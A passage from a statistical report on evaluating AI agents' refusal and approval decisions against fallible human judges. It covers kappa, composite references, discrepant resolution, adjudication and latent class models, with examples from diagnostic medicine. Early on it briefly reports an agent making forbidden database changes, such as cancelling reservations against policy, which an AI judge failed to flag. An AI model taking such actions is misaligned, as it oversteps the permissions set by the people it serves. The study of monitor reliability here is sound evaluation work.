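The least accurate agent gets a perfect score on every coefficient because it repeats all of the human's mistakes. A company that required a kappa of at least 0.6 before reducing review would accept this agent and reject the one that is never wrong.

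Kappa also changes with the mix of requests. If 20% of requests needed a refusal instead of 2%, the original agent's kappa would rise from 0.40 to 0.75, although neither judge would be any better at recognising either kind of request. Raw agreement would fall to 92.2%, and the agent's error rate would rise to 1.8%. A kappa from a test set with many difficult requests therefore can't serve as a target for an agent in ordinary use.

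A judge's agreement with itself is no better evidence that its verdicts are correct. In Norman and colleagues' audit, the small model Qwen 3 8B had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.99 when it judged the same MT-Bench comparisons repeatedly, but it changed its verdict on 19% of them when the two answers swapped places. The AI judge in Im's main experiment gave the same verdict twice in 98.2% of conversations, but it passed all 11 conversations in which the annotators found that an agent had made a forbidden change to the database, such as cancelling a reservation against policy.

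### What to report instead

The four counts are the most useful thing an evaluator can publish, because readers can calculate any coefficient from them but can't recover them from a single coefficient. The counts also show which way the disagreements go. An agent that approves 30 requests the human refused poses a different risk from one that refuses 30 requests the human approved, though both have the same disagreement rate.

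Researchers should report agreement on refusals and agreement on approvals separately, with the number of cases behind each. If the human refused 20 of 1,000 requests and the agent refused 10 of those 20, the agent matched 50% of the human's refusals, with a 95% confidence interval from about 30% to 70%. If both then approved another 1,000 easy requests, overall agreement would rise, but that interval would not narrow.

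The same counts for two people who judged the same requests help readers interpret the agent's figures, though a human baseline has limits. Kappa can also be reported to check whether the judges distinguish the two kinds of request at all. Estimating how often the agent is wrong also requires checking its answers, including those the human judge agreed with.

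## Do more judges, or a second look at disagreements, produce a reliable reference?

One person's judgments are a weak reference for checking an agent's answers, because people make mistakes. Evaluators usually try to improve the reference by combining several people's decisions, or by asking another person to settle the cases where the agent and the first person disagree. Either method can move the estimate of the agent's accuracy closer to the truth or further from it.

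### Combining judges by a fixed rule

In a composite reference, the rule for combining the judgments can matter more than the number of judges. In the earlier example with rare refusals, 2,000 of 100,000 requests need a refusal, and the agent refuses 95% of those. Each human judge refuses 80% of them and also refuses 3% of the harmless requests. If everyone's errors are independent within each class of request, the same agent gets very different scores:

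| Reference refuses when | Needed refusals it includes | Harmless requests it refuses | Error rate of the reference | Agent's apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge refuses | 1,600 | 2,940 | 3.3% | 34% |
| Either of two judges refuses | 1,920 | 5,792 | 5.9% | 24% |
| At least two of three judges refuse | 1,792 | 259 | 0.5% | 83% |
| Both of two judges refuse | 1,280 | 88 | 0.8% | 89% |

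As with a single judge, false alarms in the reference lower the agent's apparent sensitivity. If one judge's refusal is enough for the reference to record a refusal, the second judge adds 320 needed refusals and about 2,850 false alarms. A third judge under the same rule would lower the agent's apparent sensitivity to 19%. Under majority voting, one judge's false alarm doesn't enter the reference unless another judge makes the same mistake.

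The strictest rule gives the score closest to the true 95%, although its reference is less accurate than the majority's and leaves out 720 needed refusals. Leaving them out doesn't distort the score in the example because the agent is as likely to refuse those 720 as the others. In practice, the requests that both judges refuse are probably the obvious ones. The agent is likely to refuse those too, so its apparent sensitivity could exceed its true sensitivity.

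Alonzo and Pepe (1998), in *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test*, proposed counting a patient as infected if any one test is positive. This made sense for chlamydia because laboratory culture misses infections but almost never reports one that isn't there, so adding a more sensitive test finds more infections with few extra false alarms. Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues (2015), in *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies*, showed that with each added test, a composite of this kind detects more disease but also raises more false alarms, unless every test in it has perfect specificity. Human judges who refuse 3% of harmless requests are far from meeting this condition.

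*Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research*, by Dendukuri, Schiller and colleagues (2018) in the medical journal *BMJ*, extended the warning. Adding tests can make a composite less accurate, which may make the new test look worse or better than it is. The results also change with prevalence. If 20% of requests needed a refusal instead of 2%, the agent's score against the "either of two" reference would be 76% instead of 24%. An earlier *BMJ* article by an overlapping team, Naaktgeboren, Bertens and colleagues, was more favourable. *Value of composite reference standards in diagnostic research* described combining tests as a common way to improve the final classification. Composites remain in use. *Addressing the need for economic modelling*, guidance from January 2026 on reporting test evaluations, accepts them but asks researchers to explain how they dealt with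 the limitations.

### When the judges share mistakes

In the refusal example, a majority vote of five judges would raise the agent's apparent sensitivity to 94%. But this requires the judges to make their mistakes independently and each to be right more than half the time on that kind of case. If each judge recognises only 40% of forged invoices, a majority vote of three judges recognises 35%, and a majority vote of nine recognises 27%.

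Adding judges doesn't correct mistakes they share. Suppose the judges' handbook wrongly tells them to refuse a type of request that makes up 2% of the harmless ones, or 1,960 requests. Each judge still refuses 3% of harmless requests in total, the same error rate as before. But an agent that doesn't follow the handbook now scores 46% against the majority vote of three judges, down from 83%, and it would stay below 49% however many judges voted.

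If the agent learned from the same handbook and also refuses all 1,960 of those requests, its apparent sensitivity rises to 97%, even though it now wrongly refuses about 2,920 harmless requests instead of 980. The composite counts those 1,960 refusals as correct, although they are the mistakes the evaluator would most want to find.

The constructed example in the typhoid meta-analysis shows the same effect with a composite of two medical tests. The new test detects 80% of infected patients. Against the composite, it appears to detect 52.5% if its errors are independent of those of both reference tests, but 75.4% if its errors have a correlation of 0.7 with those of one reference test. The 75.4% figure is closer to the truth only because two biases partly cancel. The same correlation raises the new test's apparent specificity from 85.2% to 92.6%, while the other figures imply that the true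 value is 90%.

The agent and the reference share the most errors when the agent's own answer is part of the reference. In the refusal example, an agent exactly as good as the human judges has a sensitivity of 80%. Its apparent sensitivity is 70% when measured against a majority of three people, but 83% if the agent replaces one of the three, because the reference can then differ from the agent's answer only when both people disagree with it. A company could make this mistake without noticing if one of its three human judges had read the agent's draft first.

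### Expert panels

A panel of experts can weigh evidence that a fixed rule ignores. One member may notice that a signature doesn't match, and the others can change their minds. But a confident or senior member can also persuade the others of something false. Once the members have discussed a case, their judgments are no longer independent.

*Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* reviewed 81 medical studies from before June 2012 in which a panel decided who had the disease. Three quarters of the panels had three members or fewer, which the review describes as low given that researchers use panels when the diagnosis is not straightforward. Most panels decided in a joint meeting rather than by combining separate votes. Only 31% of the studies hid the result of the test being evaluated from the panel, and only 21% reported how reproducible the panel's decisions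 were.

Some of these studies used methods that would suit evaluating agents. In two, the panel diagnosed patients first without the new test's result and then with it, so the researchers could see how far the result changed the panel's diagnoses. In 25 of the 58 studies that described the form of the final diagnosis, the panel recorded its certainty or used several categories instead of yes or no. Dendukuri and colleagues criticise composites for discarding this kind of uncertainty. If a panel marks claims as "unclear", the evaluator can recalculate the agent's error rate with those claims counted either way.

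### Settling only the disagreements

Panels are expensive, so evaluators often use them only where the agent and the first human judge disagree. Medical researchers call this *discrepant resolution*. Another judge, the adjudicator, decides who was right in each disagreement, and the evaluator assumes that the agent and the first judge were right wherever they agreed.

Suppose a human is wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases and an agent on 80, including 40 on which both are wrong. If each case has two possible answers, they disagree on 100 cases. A perfect adjudicator finds the agent wrong in 40 of these and the human in 60. The evaluator then reports an agent error rate of 4%, when the true rate is 8%.

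| | Human right | Human wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent right** | 860 (not checked) | 60 (adjudicated) |
| **Agent wrong** | 40 (adjudicated) | 40 (not checked) |

Even a perfect adjudicator would miss these 40 errors, because they are among the 900 agreements, which it doesn't review. With a perfect adjudicator, discrepant resolution always understates the agent's error rate by the shared error rate.

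Adjudication can therefore give a worse estimate than no adjudication. In this example, the agent's true error rate is 8%, the disagreement rate is 10%, and the adjudicated figure is 4%. Adjudication brings the estimate closer to the truth only if the agent repeats less than a third of the human's mistakes, and here it repeats 40%. In the refusal example, the agent repeats about 1.5% of them, and perfect adjudication puts its error rate at 1.03%, much closer to the true rate of 1.08% than the disagreement rate of 4.3% is. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, reached the same general conclusion for sensitivity and specificity. They found that resolved figures are always higher than the original ones, but either can be closer to the truth.

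Evaluators can easily mistake that rise for a correction. The FDA points out that even settling the disagreements by coin toss would raise apparent agreement. In the 1,000 cases, coin tosses would decide about 50 disagreements in the agent's favor and cut its apparent error rate from 10% to 5%.

### The dispute over chlamydia tests

According to Alonzo and Pepe, laboratories had used discrepant resolution since at least 1984. It became popular for evaluating the new genetic tests for chlamydia because researchers wanted to count infections that these tests found and culture missed as correct results. In *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, Hadgu (1996) objected that the method makes a test's sensitivity and specificity look too high even if the resolving test is perfect. He concluded that nobody should use it for this purpose.

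Sensitivity looks too high for two reasons. Infections that both tests miss are not counted, and healthy people whom both tests wrongly flag are counted as detected infections. In an earlier example, 10% of requests needed a refusal, and the agent and the human each independently missed half of these. Even if an adjudicator resolved every disagreement correctly, the agent's measured sensitivity would be 67% instead of the true 50%, mainly because the quarter of needed refusals that both missed would never be reviewed. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, calculated that the bias is usually upward and that it affects sensitivity particularly when few specimens are abnormal. The same would apply to an agent that rarely receives a request it should refuse.

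Alonzo and Pepe illustrate the problem with data from 324 patients at clinics in China and Taiwan. The enzyme immunoassay under evaluation detected 20 of the 23 infections found by culture, a sensitivity of 87.0%. The two tests disagreed on ten patients. After PCR, a genetic test, resolved those ten cases, the measured sensitivity rose to 92.3% (24 of 26).

PCR results were also available for the 294 patients who were negative on both tests, and two were positive. Alonzo and Pepe's composite, which counts anyone positive on culture or PCR as infected, includes those two and one culture-positive patient whom PCR had not confirmed. The test's sensitivity against this composite is 82.8% (24 of 29). Its estimated sensitivity is therefore higher than it was against culture when PCR checks only the disagreements, but lower when PCR also checks the patients negative on both tests and the composite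 defines infection.

A few errors among the agreements can change the sensitivity substantially. If nine of the 294 had been positive on PCR instead of two, the sensitivity would have been 66.7%. The specificity would have fallen only from 99% to 98% even if half of the 294 had been positive. For an agent that seldom needs to refuse, the disagreements may therefore be enough to estimate how often it refuses harmless requests, as long as the human rarely makes the same wrong refusal. To estimate how many dangerous requests it lets through, somebody has to check requests that both the agent and the human approved.

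The practice continued despite the criticism. *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test*, a 2022 study in Chinese hospitals, used DNA sequencing to settle disagreements between two chlamydia tests and then reported a sensitivity of 100% on urine samples. An infection that both tests missed could not have lowered that figure. *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests (NAATs)*, a 2019 systematic review, warned that published estimates for such tests may be too high for this reason.

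AI evaluations can go wrong in the same way. If the expert in Ranjit and colleagues' study of suicide records had reviewed only disagreements, the model's error rate on the harder variables would have appeared to be about 20% instead of about 30%.

### Checking some of the agreements

Checking a random sample of the agreements is enough to estimate the missing errors. Suppose the perfect adjudicator also checks 225 of the 900 agreements, chosen at random, and finds ten shared errors. Each checked agreement represents four, so the estimate is 40 shared errors among the 900. Adding these to the agent's errors among the disagreements gives the correct error rate of 8%. With a sample of this size, the 95% interval for the error rate across the 1,000 cases is about 6% to 10%.

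The weighting is essential because the adjudicator checked all of the disagreements but only a quarter of the agreements. Without it, the 50 agent errors found in the 325 checked cases would give a misleading error rate of 15%. The FDA accepts this design if the evaluator adjusts for the sampling and the adjudicator is a true reference standard.

Hawkins and colleagues work out the method for medical tests. In their invented data, a new test has a sensitivity of 90% against a fallible reference. When a perfect test checks 200 randomly chosen specimens from each of the four combinations of results, including the agreements, the estimate rises to 95.6%. Their figures imply that resolving only the disagreements would have given 98.6%. They calculate that these 800 checks give as much information about sensitivity as 1,450 checks of specimens chosen without regard to the first two results. A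 later section explains how to choose such samples for agents.

Umemneku Chikere and colleagues are less confident and call for research on whether checking some agreements adequately removes the bias. Their caution is justified when the adjudicator is fallible, because an adjudicator who shares the judges' blind spots will approve their shared errors, even with a larger sample.

An evaluator who already knows the human's error rate on these cases doesn't need the extra checks. If the human is wrong in 10% of cases, and adjudication shows that only the human was wrong in 6%, then both were wrong in the remaining 4%. Adding the 4% of cases where only the agent was wrong gives an agent error rate of 8%. Without the human's error rate or the extra checks, adjudication still shows that the agent is wrong in at least 4% of cases.

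### What adjudication measures correctly

Discrepant resolution still correctly measures the difference between the agent's error rate and the human's, because the errors they share cancel out. In the 1,000 cases, the adjudicated error rates are 4% for the agent and 6% for the human, and the true rates are 8% and 10%, so the agent's rate is two percentage points lower in both comparisons.

The FDA's example shows this. A new test and a fallible older one disagree on nine of 220 patients, and a perfect test shows that the new one is right about eight of those. The new test is wrong about eight patients in total, because both tests are also wrong about seven patients on whom they agree. Checking only the disagreements would miss those seven, so the new test would appear to make one error instead of eight, and the older test eight instead of 15. The new test makes seven fewer errors than the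 older one by either count.

Such a difference can depend on few cases. If humans make 60 mistakes and the agent makes 40 in the same 1,000 cases, the 95% interval for the agent's advantage is about zero to four percentage points. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, the 20 disagreements over permissions split too evenly to show whether the human or the model was better.

### When a better agent can do without the reviewer

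Whether a two-point advantage justifies removing the human depends on what the human's answer is used for. The table shows three ways of handling the same 1,000 cases.

| Arrangement | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| The human decides, and the agent's answer has no effect | 100 |
| The agent decides alone | 80 |
| Both decide separately, and a perfect adjudicator settles disagreements | 40 |

If the human's answer always prevails, removing the human lowers the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 80. But if disagreements go to an adjudicator who is always right, removing the human raises the number from 40 to 80. A person who is less accurate than the agent can therefore still help show where the agent may be wrong. An imperfect adjudicator also improves on the agent alone if they are wrong on fewer than 40 of the 100 disagreements, because the agent is wrong on 40 of them. *Auditing for Human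 Expertise* (2023) similarly points out that in prediction, an expert may use information that no algorithm trained on the available data could capture, even if the algorithm is much more accurate overall.

Dangerous approvals and needless refusals also need separate counts. Suppose the agent's 40 unshared errors are 30 dangerous approvals and 10 needless refusals, while the human's 60 are 10 dangerous approvals and 50 needless refusals. Replacing the human with the agent would then prevent 40 needless refusals but add 20 dangerous approvals. A shop might accept that trade-off for refunds, but a clinic probably shouldn't accept it for prescriptions.

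The human in the comparison also often works differently from the reviewer whose job is in question. For example, the judge may decide without seeing the agent's drafts, while the reviewer reads them and changes a few. In that case, it is better to adjudicate the reviewer's changes. If reviewers change 50 of 1,000 drafts, and 20 of the changes correct a mistake while 30 spoil a correct decision, then removing review would result in ten fewer errors. The drafts that reviewers leave unchanged don't affect this calculation, because they would be the same without review. They may still contain many errors, which matter if the organisation has to keep wrong decisions below a fixed limit.

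### Who should adjudicate

The example so far assumes a perfect adjudicator, but real ones make mistakes. If the adjudicator is wrong in a tenth of the disagreements, regardless of who was right, the agent's measured advantage shrinks from 2 points to 1.6. Mistakes that favour one side can reverse the result. If the adjudicator wrongly sides with the human in only 11 of the 60 cases that the agent got right, and makes no other mistakes, the human will appear more accurate.

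This may explain why authorities disagree about adjudicators who make mistakes. Glasziou and colleagues accept them as long as they are fair, while the FDA says that an adjudicator who falls short of a reference standard provides "little or no useable information". The arithmetic supports Glasziou and colleagues when the adjudicator is fair. But fairness is hard to prove without a better reference, and the FDA's position is the safer default where a wrong conclusion could hurt someone.

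*A retrospective evaluation of the Euroarray STI-11 multiplex system* shows how an adjudicator can rely on the same evidence as one side. Euroarray is a genetic test for eight causes of sexually transmitted infections. A third genetic test settled 52 disagreements between Euroarray and the reference tests, and agreed with Euroarray in 34. But the third test used the same DNA preparation as Euroarray. If the microbe's DNA had been lost from a sample, the third test would probably have confirmed a false negative from Euroarray.

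An adjudicator of agent decisions has the same problem if the file is incomplete, so they should be able to check other sources, such as payment records or the customer. Colleagues who trained under the human judge and language models related to the agent are poor adjudicators because they may share the judge's or the agent's mistakes. Asking the same judge again or rerunning the agent is no substitute for an adjudicator. The FDA rejects the equivalent in medicine because repeating one of two conflicting tests provides no useful information about which is right.

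The adjudicator should also decide each case from the evidence before seeing either answer. An adjudicator who knows which answer came from the agent may side with a colleague or defer to the agent. Even if the answers are unlabeled, an adjudicator who knows that every case is a disagreement may look for subtle problems they would otherwise ignore. Mixing in unmarked, randomly chosen agreements keeps the adjudicator from knowing which cases are disagreements. Those agreements also provide the estimate of errors that the agent and human judges share. Utah's prescription pilot also uses second reviews, and a later section covers which of its cases received them.

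## Can error rates be estimated when no judge is trusted?

Adjudication and random checks both need someone whose answers are right or nearly right, but a *latent class model* does not. It treats the right answer for each case, such as whether a request needs a refusal, as a hidden class. It then estimates every judge's error rates from how often each combination of the judges' answers occurs. The agent is treated as one of the judges, and nobody has to decide in advance which judge is the most reliable.

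Medical statisticians developed these models for tests without a gold standard, but they knew the problem also affected machines. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) gives the example of a computer's diagnoses scored against a physician's.

### Counting the unknowns

An agent and a human who each approve or refuse can produce four combinations of answers. The shares of the four add up to 100%, so they give the evaluator only three independent numbers. But there are five unknowns: the prevalence, plus a sensitivity and a specificity for each judge. Many different sets of error rates therefore produce the same four shares. The corrections in an earlier section avoided this problem by assuming that the human's sensitivity and specificity were known, which leaves three unknowns.

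Each further judge adds two unknowns but doubles the number of combinations. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk from Misclassified Data*, give the count:

| Judges | Unknowns | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 |

Three judges are the minimum. A fourth leaves six facts to spare, which an evaluator can use to test whether the model fits.

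This count assumes conditional independence, which means that the chance of two humans both missing a needed refusal is the product of their separate miss rates. Without that assumption, every combination of answers has its own unknown frequency in each class, so three judges give 15 unknowns but only seven facts. Adding judges doesn't help, because the unknowns always outnumber the facts by more than two to one. The error rates can therefore be estimated only if the evaluator assumes something about the judges' errors.

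### Two judges and two groups of cases

Hui and Walter add a second group of cases instead of a third judge. If the groups have different prevalences but each judge's accuracy is the same in both, the second group adds three facts and only one unknown, its prevalence. That makes six facts for six unknowns. An insurer could apply the method to an agent and a claims handler by comparing their judgments on two kinds of claim, one with much more fraud than the other.

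Their example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer tine test, in 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated a prevalence of 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium, and miss rates of 3.4% for the Mantoux test and 3.1% for the tine test. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis a laboratory culture had confirmed, the Mantoux test had missed 3.0% and the tine test 3.3%. The estimated miss rates agree well with these figures, but the example was easy. The prevalences differed so much that treating the Mantoux test as perfect gave nearly the same error rates for the tine test.

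The method can also give very imprecise estimates. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, describes how Gastwirth and Sinclair applied it to 411 American burglary and car theft trials from the 1950s in which both the judge and the jury had recorded a verdict. The two crimes served as the two groups. Juries appeared to acquit 19% of guilty defendants, with a standard error of four percentage points. Judges appeared to convict no innocent defendants, but that estimate had a standard error of 40 percentage points, so it is almost no guide to how often judges convict innocent people.

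Equal accuracy in both groups is also a strong assumption. *Latent class evaluation of the performance of serological tests for exposure to Brucella spp.*, a study of livestock in Tanzania, calls it difficult to meet. Suppose an agent works at two branches, where 10% and 40% of claims should be refused. At both branches, it refuses 90% of the claims it should refuse and 5% of the others. The human wrongly refuses 10% of good claims at both branches, but catches 80% of bad claims at the first and only 70% at the second, which is busier. Even if all errors are independent, the method estimates that the agent wrongly refuses 3% of good claims instead of 5%, because the human's accuracy differs between the branches.

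### The solution for three judges

With three judges, a few lines of arithmetic give the answer. Suppose that 30% of requests need a refusal, that the agent has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and that two humans each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The agent is wrong in 6.5% of cases and each human in 13%. If all errors are independent within each class, 1,000 requests would on average look like this:

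| | Both humans refuse | One human refuses | Neither human refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent refuses** | 173 | 93 | 39 |
| **Agent approves** | 26 | 129 | 540 |

The evaluator sees these counts and which human refused in the middle column, but not the error rates. The agent refuses 30.5% of requests, and each human refuses 31%.

The solution starts from the *covariance* between two judges. Here, that is the share of requests both refuse minus the share they would both refuse if their answers were unrelated. The agent and a human both refuse 21.95% of requests. Their individual refusal rates are 30.5% and 31%, so if their answers were unrelated, they would both refuse 30.5% × 31%, or 9.455%. The covariance is therefore about 0.125. For the two humans it is 0.103.

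If errors are independent within each class, judges agree more than chance only because they respond to the same hidden class. The covariance between their labels then depends on each judge's *discrimination*, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1 and measures how well the judge separates the two classes. Discrimination is 0.85 for the agent and 0.70 for each human.

- covariance = prevalence × (1 − prevalence) × one judge's discrimination × the other's

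Multiplying the agent's covariances with the two humans, and dividing by the humans' covariance with each other, removes the humans' discrimination:

- prevalence × (1 − prevalence) × agent's discrimination² = 0.125 × 0.125 / 0.103 = 0.152

To find the prevalence, the evaluator needs a measure that involves all three judges at once. This is the *third moment*. For each request, take each judge's answer (1 for a refusal, 0 for an approval), subtract that judge's refusal rate, and multiply the three results. The average over all requests is 0.035. In terms of the unknowns:

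- third moment = prevalence × (1 − prevalence) × (1 − 2 × prevalence) × the three judges' discriminations

Dividing it by the square root of the product of the three covariances leaves a number, V, that depends only on the prevalence:

- V = 0.035 / √(0.125 × 0.125 × 0.103) = 0.87
- prevalence = ½ × (1 − V / √(4 + V²)) = 0.30

With a prevalence of 30%, the agent's discrimination is √(0.152 / 0.21), or 0.85. Its error rates follow from its refusal rate:

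- agent sensitivity = 0.305 + 0.70 × 0.85 = 0.90
- agent false alarm rate = 0.305 − 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.05

*Insights into Latent Class Analysis* (Pepe and Janes, 2005) derives this solution for medical tests, and *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) uses the same relations for language models that judge agents. In the example, the agent disagrees with each human on 17.6% of requests, almost three times its true error rate of 6.5%, which the calculation recovers without an answer key.

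There is always a second solution. The same counts would arise if 70% of requests needed a refusal, all three judges were usually wrong, and the agent refused only 5% of the requests it should refuse and 90% of the others. The evaluator has to rule this out by assuming that the judges do better than chance. This assumption is usually safe, but it can fail on cases that mislead everyone.

Estimating error rates from a real sample adds uncertainty. Walter and Irwig analyse chest X-rays of 1,692 workers at asbestos mines and mills, each read independently by three experienced readers looking for thickening of the lung's lining. The model estimated that 5.4% of the men had it and that the readers missed 24%, 36% and 25% of those cases. The standard error for the first reader's miss rate was 11 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 45%. The interval is wide despite the large sample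 because, by the model's estimate, only about 90 of the men had the condition.

### Iterative estimation and prior information

With more judges or more than two answers, a computer has to search for the solution. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to do this for errors in patient records. The procedure begins with a guess about each case, such as the majority answer, and then repeats two steps:

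1. Treat the current guesses as correct and calculate the prevalence and each judge's error rates from them.
2. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each case belongs to each class.

It stops when the figures no longer change. Dawid and Skene call it "slow but sure".

The second step gives more weight to the more accurate judges. In the example above, a request that only the agent refuses has a 28% chance of needing a refusal, while a request that only one human refuses has a 7% chance. If both humans refuse and the agent approves, the chance is 74%. A majority vote would ignore the agent's greater accuracy.

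The same method covers a claims handler who can pay, refuse or ask for more documents. With three judges and three options, there are 20 unknowns and 26 facts to estimate them from. The number of unknowns grows quickly with more judges and options. In one of Dawid and Skene's examples, five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale, which leaves 63 unknowns. Walter and Irwig expect such estimates to be unstable except in very large samples.

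The procedure also often returns error rates of exactly 0% or 100%, which are seldom plausible. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, therefore prefer a Bayesian version, which combines the data with prior beliefs about the judges. Their software's default prior is roughly equivalent to having seen each judge decide eight cases of each class and get 60% of them right. The prior hardly affects estimates from a large sample, but if only ten requests needed a refusal and a judge refused all ten, it would lower the judge's estimated sensitivity from 100% to about 82%.

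A Bayesian model can also use priors in place of missing information, so it will produce estimates even with two judges and one group of cases. Those estimates will depend on the prior no matter how many cases the evaluator collects. Relying on the prior is reasonable if it comes from a careful earlier check of the same human judges, but if it is a guess, the estimated error rate is partly a guess too.

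### What happens when judges share mistakes

Everything so far assumes that errors are independent within each class. Agents and people often violate this assumption, for instance by relying on the same manual or incomplete file.

If two humans judge 1,000 cases and make the same 50 mistakes and no others, they always agree, so the model estimates that both have an error rate of zero and treats their answers as the hidden class. An agent that is right on those 50 cases but wrong on 30 others contradicts the humans on 80 cases, so the model estimates its error rate at 8%, although the true rate is 3%. A second agent that repeats all 50 human mistakes and makes 30 more contradicts the humans on only 30 cases, so the model estimates its error rate at 3%, although the true rate is 8%. The model fits the counts perfectly in both cases, yet an evaluator who relied on it would choose the worse agent.

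Weaker dependence has the same effect to a smaller degree. The next table uses the earlier example with 30% prevalence but adds a correlation between two judges' errors within each class. The true error rates stay at 6.5% for the agent and 13% for each human.

| Which errors are correlated | Agent's estimated error | First human's | Second human's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 13.0% | 13.0% |
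| The two humans', at 0.2 | 9.9% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| The two humans', at 0.5 | 13.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| The agent's and first human's, at 0.2 | 4.2% | 11.2% | 14.8% |
| The agent's and first human's, at 0.5 | 1.1% | 8.6% | 17.0% |

If two of the judges tend to err on the same cases, the model underestimates their error rates and overestimates the third judge's. When the two humans' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the model estimates that the agent errs more than twice as often as they do, when the reverse is true. When the agent's errors have that correlation with the first human's, the model estimates the agent's error rate at about a sixth of its true value. The disagreement rate between the agent and that human, 9.4%, would be a closer estimate.

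Walter and Irwig warn of this effect. In their X-ray example, the second reader appeared to be the least accurate, but they note that this reader may have been no worse than the others if the first and third tended to make the same mistakes.

Pepe and Janes tested a latent class model on data that included a gold standard. The data covered three hearing tests on 666 people. According to the gold standard, 42% had impaired hearing, but the model, which did not use it, estimated 54%.

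| | Sensitivity, model | Sensitivity, gold standard | False alarms, model | False alarms, gold standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 84% | 66% | 13% | 40% |
| Second test | 76% | 62% | 13% | 36% |
| Third test | 90% | 75% | 31% | 54% |

These figures imply that the first test was wrong about 37% of people, while the model put its error rate at about 15%. The first test disagreed with each of the others on 28% or 29% of people. Disagreement therefore also understated its error rate, but by much less than the model did.

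The model's estimates for individual people were also wrong. For people who tested positive on all three tests, the estimated probability of impaired hearing was 99%, but only 63% had it. For those who tested negative on all three, the estimate was under 1%, but 23% had it.

Spencer reports a similar result from a survey of 954 University of Maryland graduates, in which researchers asked about poor grades in three ways. The model estimated that two of the questions missed only 2% and 1% of the people who had received a D or an F, but university records showed that each missed about a quarter. Someone who has forgotten a bad grade, or doesn't want to mention it, will probably leave it out of every answer, and the model counts consistent answers as accurate.

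Spencer explains why such underestimates are common, building on a result Uebersax published in 1988. The model's hidden classes are the ones that best account for the judges' agreement, and judges look at least as accurate when scored against these classes as when scored against the true ones. The result holds only if, once the hidden class is known, the true answer doesn't help predict the judges' answers. An agent that is right where two humans share a mistake breaks this condition, because its answer follows the truth and not the hidden class. The model can then overstate the agent's error, as it did for the agent with 30 mistakes.

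The hidden class may also not be what the evaluator thinks it is. If the agent and both humans apply an outdated refund limit, the model will divide claims into those above and below the old limit, and the evaluator will label one group "should be refused". Spencer raises a related difficulty with trials, where a jury that acquits a guilty defendant because the evidence is too weak is wrong by one standard and right by another. The verdicts don't determine which standard the hidden class represents.

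### Models that fit equally well and disagree

One remedy is to include the dependence in the model. According to Spencer, Vacek did this in 1985 by allowing the errors of two tests to be correlated, and others have since proposed many variants. But each correlation adds an unknown, and three judges provide only enough facts to estimate the model without correlations. *Bayesian approaches to modeling the conditional dependence between multiple diagnostic tests* (2001) states that classical methods need at least four tests to model dependence, and uses prior information when there are fewer.

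The last row of the table of correlated errors shows how much is left open. An evaluator who had only those counts could assume any of several correlations between the agent's and the first human's errors:

| Assumed correlation | Agent's estimated error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% |
| 0.2 | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 6.5% |
| 0.6 | 10% |

All four models reproduce the counts exactly, so neither a test of fit nor a larger sample can help the evaluator choose between them.

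A fourth judge helps less than the count of unknowns suggests. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) shows that the estimates can be biased if the model assumes the wrong form of dependence between the judges' errors. With few judges, the usual checks may not distinguish one form from another. For example, errors may coincide because a small group of cases misleads every judge, or because difficulty varies gradually across all cases. Both forms can produce almost the same pattern of answers but imply different error rates.

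Evaluators can also miss dependence between errors. In *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models*, Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues (2016) used three real studies as the basis for simulating data with correlated errors. At the sample sizes typical of diagnostic studies, tests of fit often failed to detect violations of independence large enough to matter, so a good fit is weak evidence that errors are independent.

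*Latent Class Models in Diagnostic Studies When There is No Reference Standard* (2014) reviewed 64 diagnostic studies that used latent class models. In 61% of them, the model relied mainly on the assumption of independence within two classes, and 28% reported nothing readers could use to check the assumptions or the model's performance.

Researchers disagree about how serious this is. Pepe and Janes concluded in their 2005 draft that one cannot endorse the results of latent class analysis "as being scientific". In the milder published version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), they ask researchers to justify their assumptions about dependence carefully, partly from a clear definition of the disease and biological knowledge of how the tests work. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies involving imperfect diagnostic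 tests* (2016) found less cause for concern. In its simulations, a patient characteristic influenced two tests at once, and ignoring the dependence generally caused little bias, even when the influence was moderate. When there was bias, adding a covariance term to the model worked well.

That optimism probably isn't justified for most comparisons of agents. Hui and Walter considered independence reasonable when two medical tests rely on unrelated evidence, such as an X-ray and a blood sample, but an agent and two claims handlers usually read the same file. AI judges may be even less independent. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of public data on web agents in which a measure of dependence between AI judges ranged from 0.41 to 0.70 among runs with the same outcome and similar length. Two of those judges were built on the same model.

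### Asking one model many times

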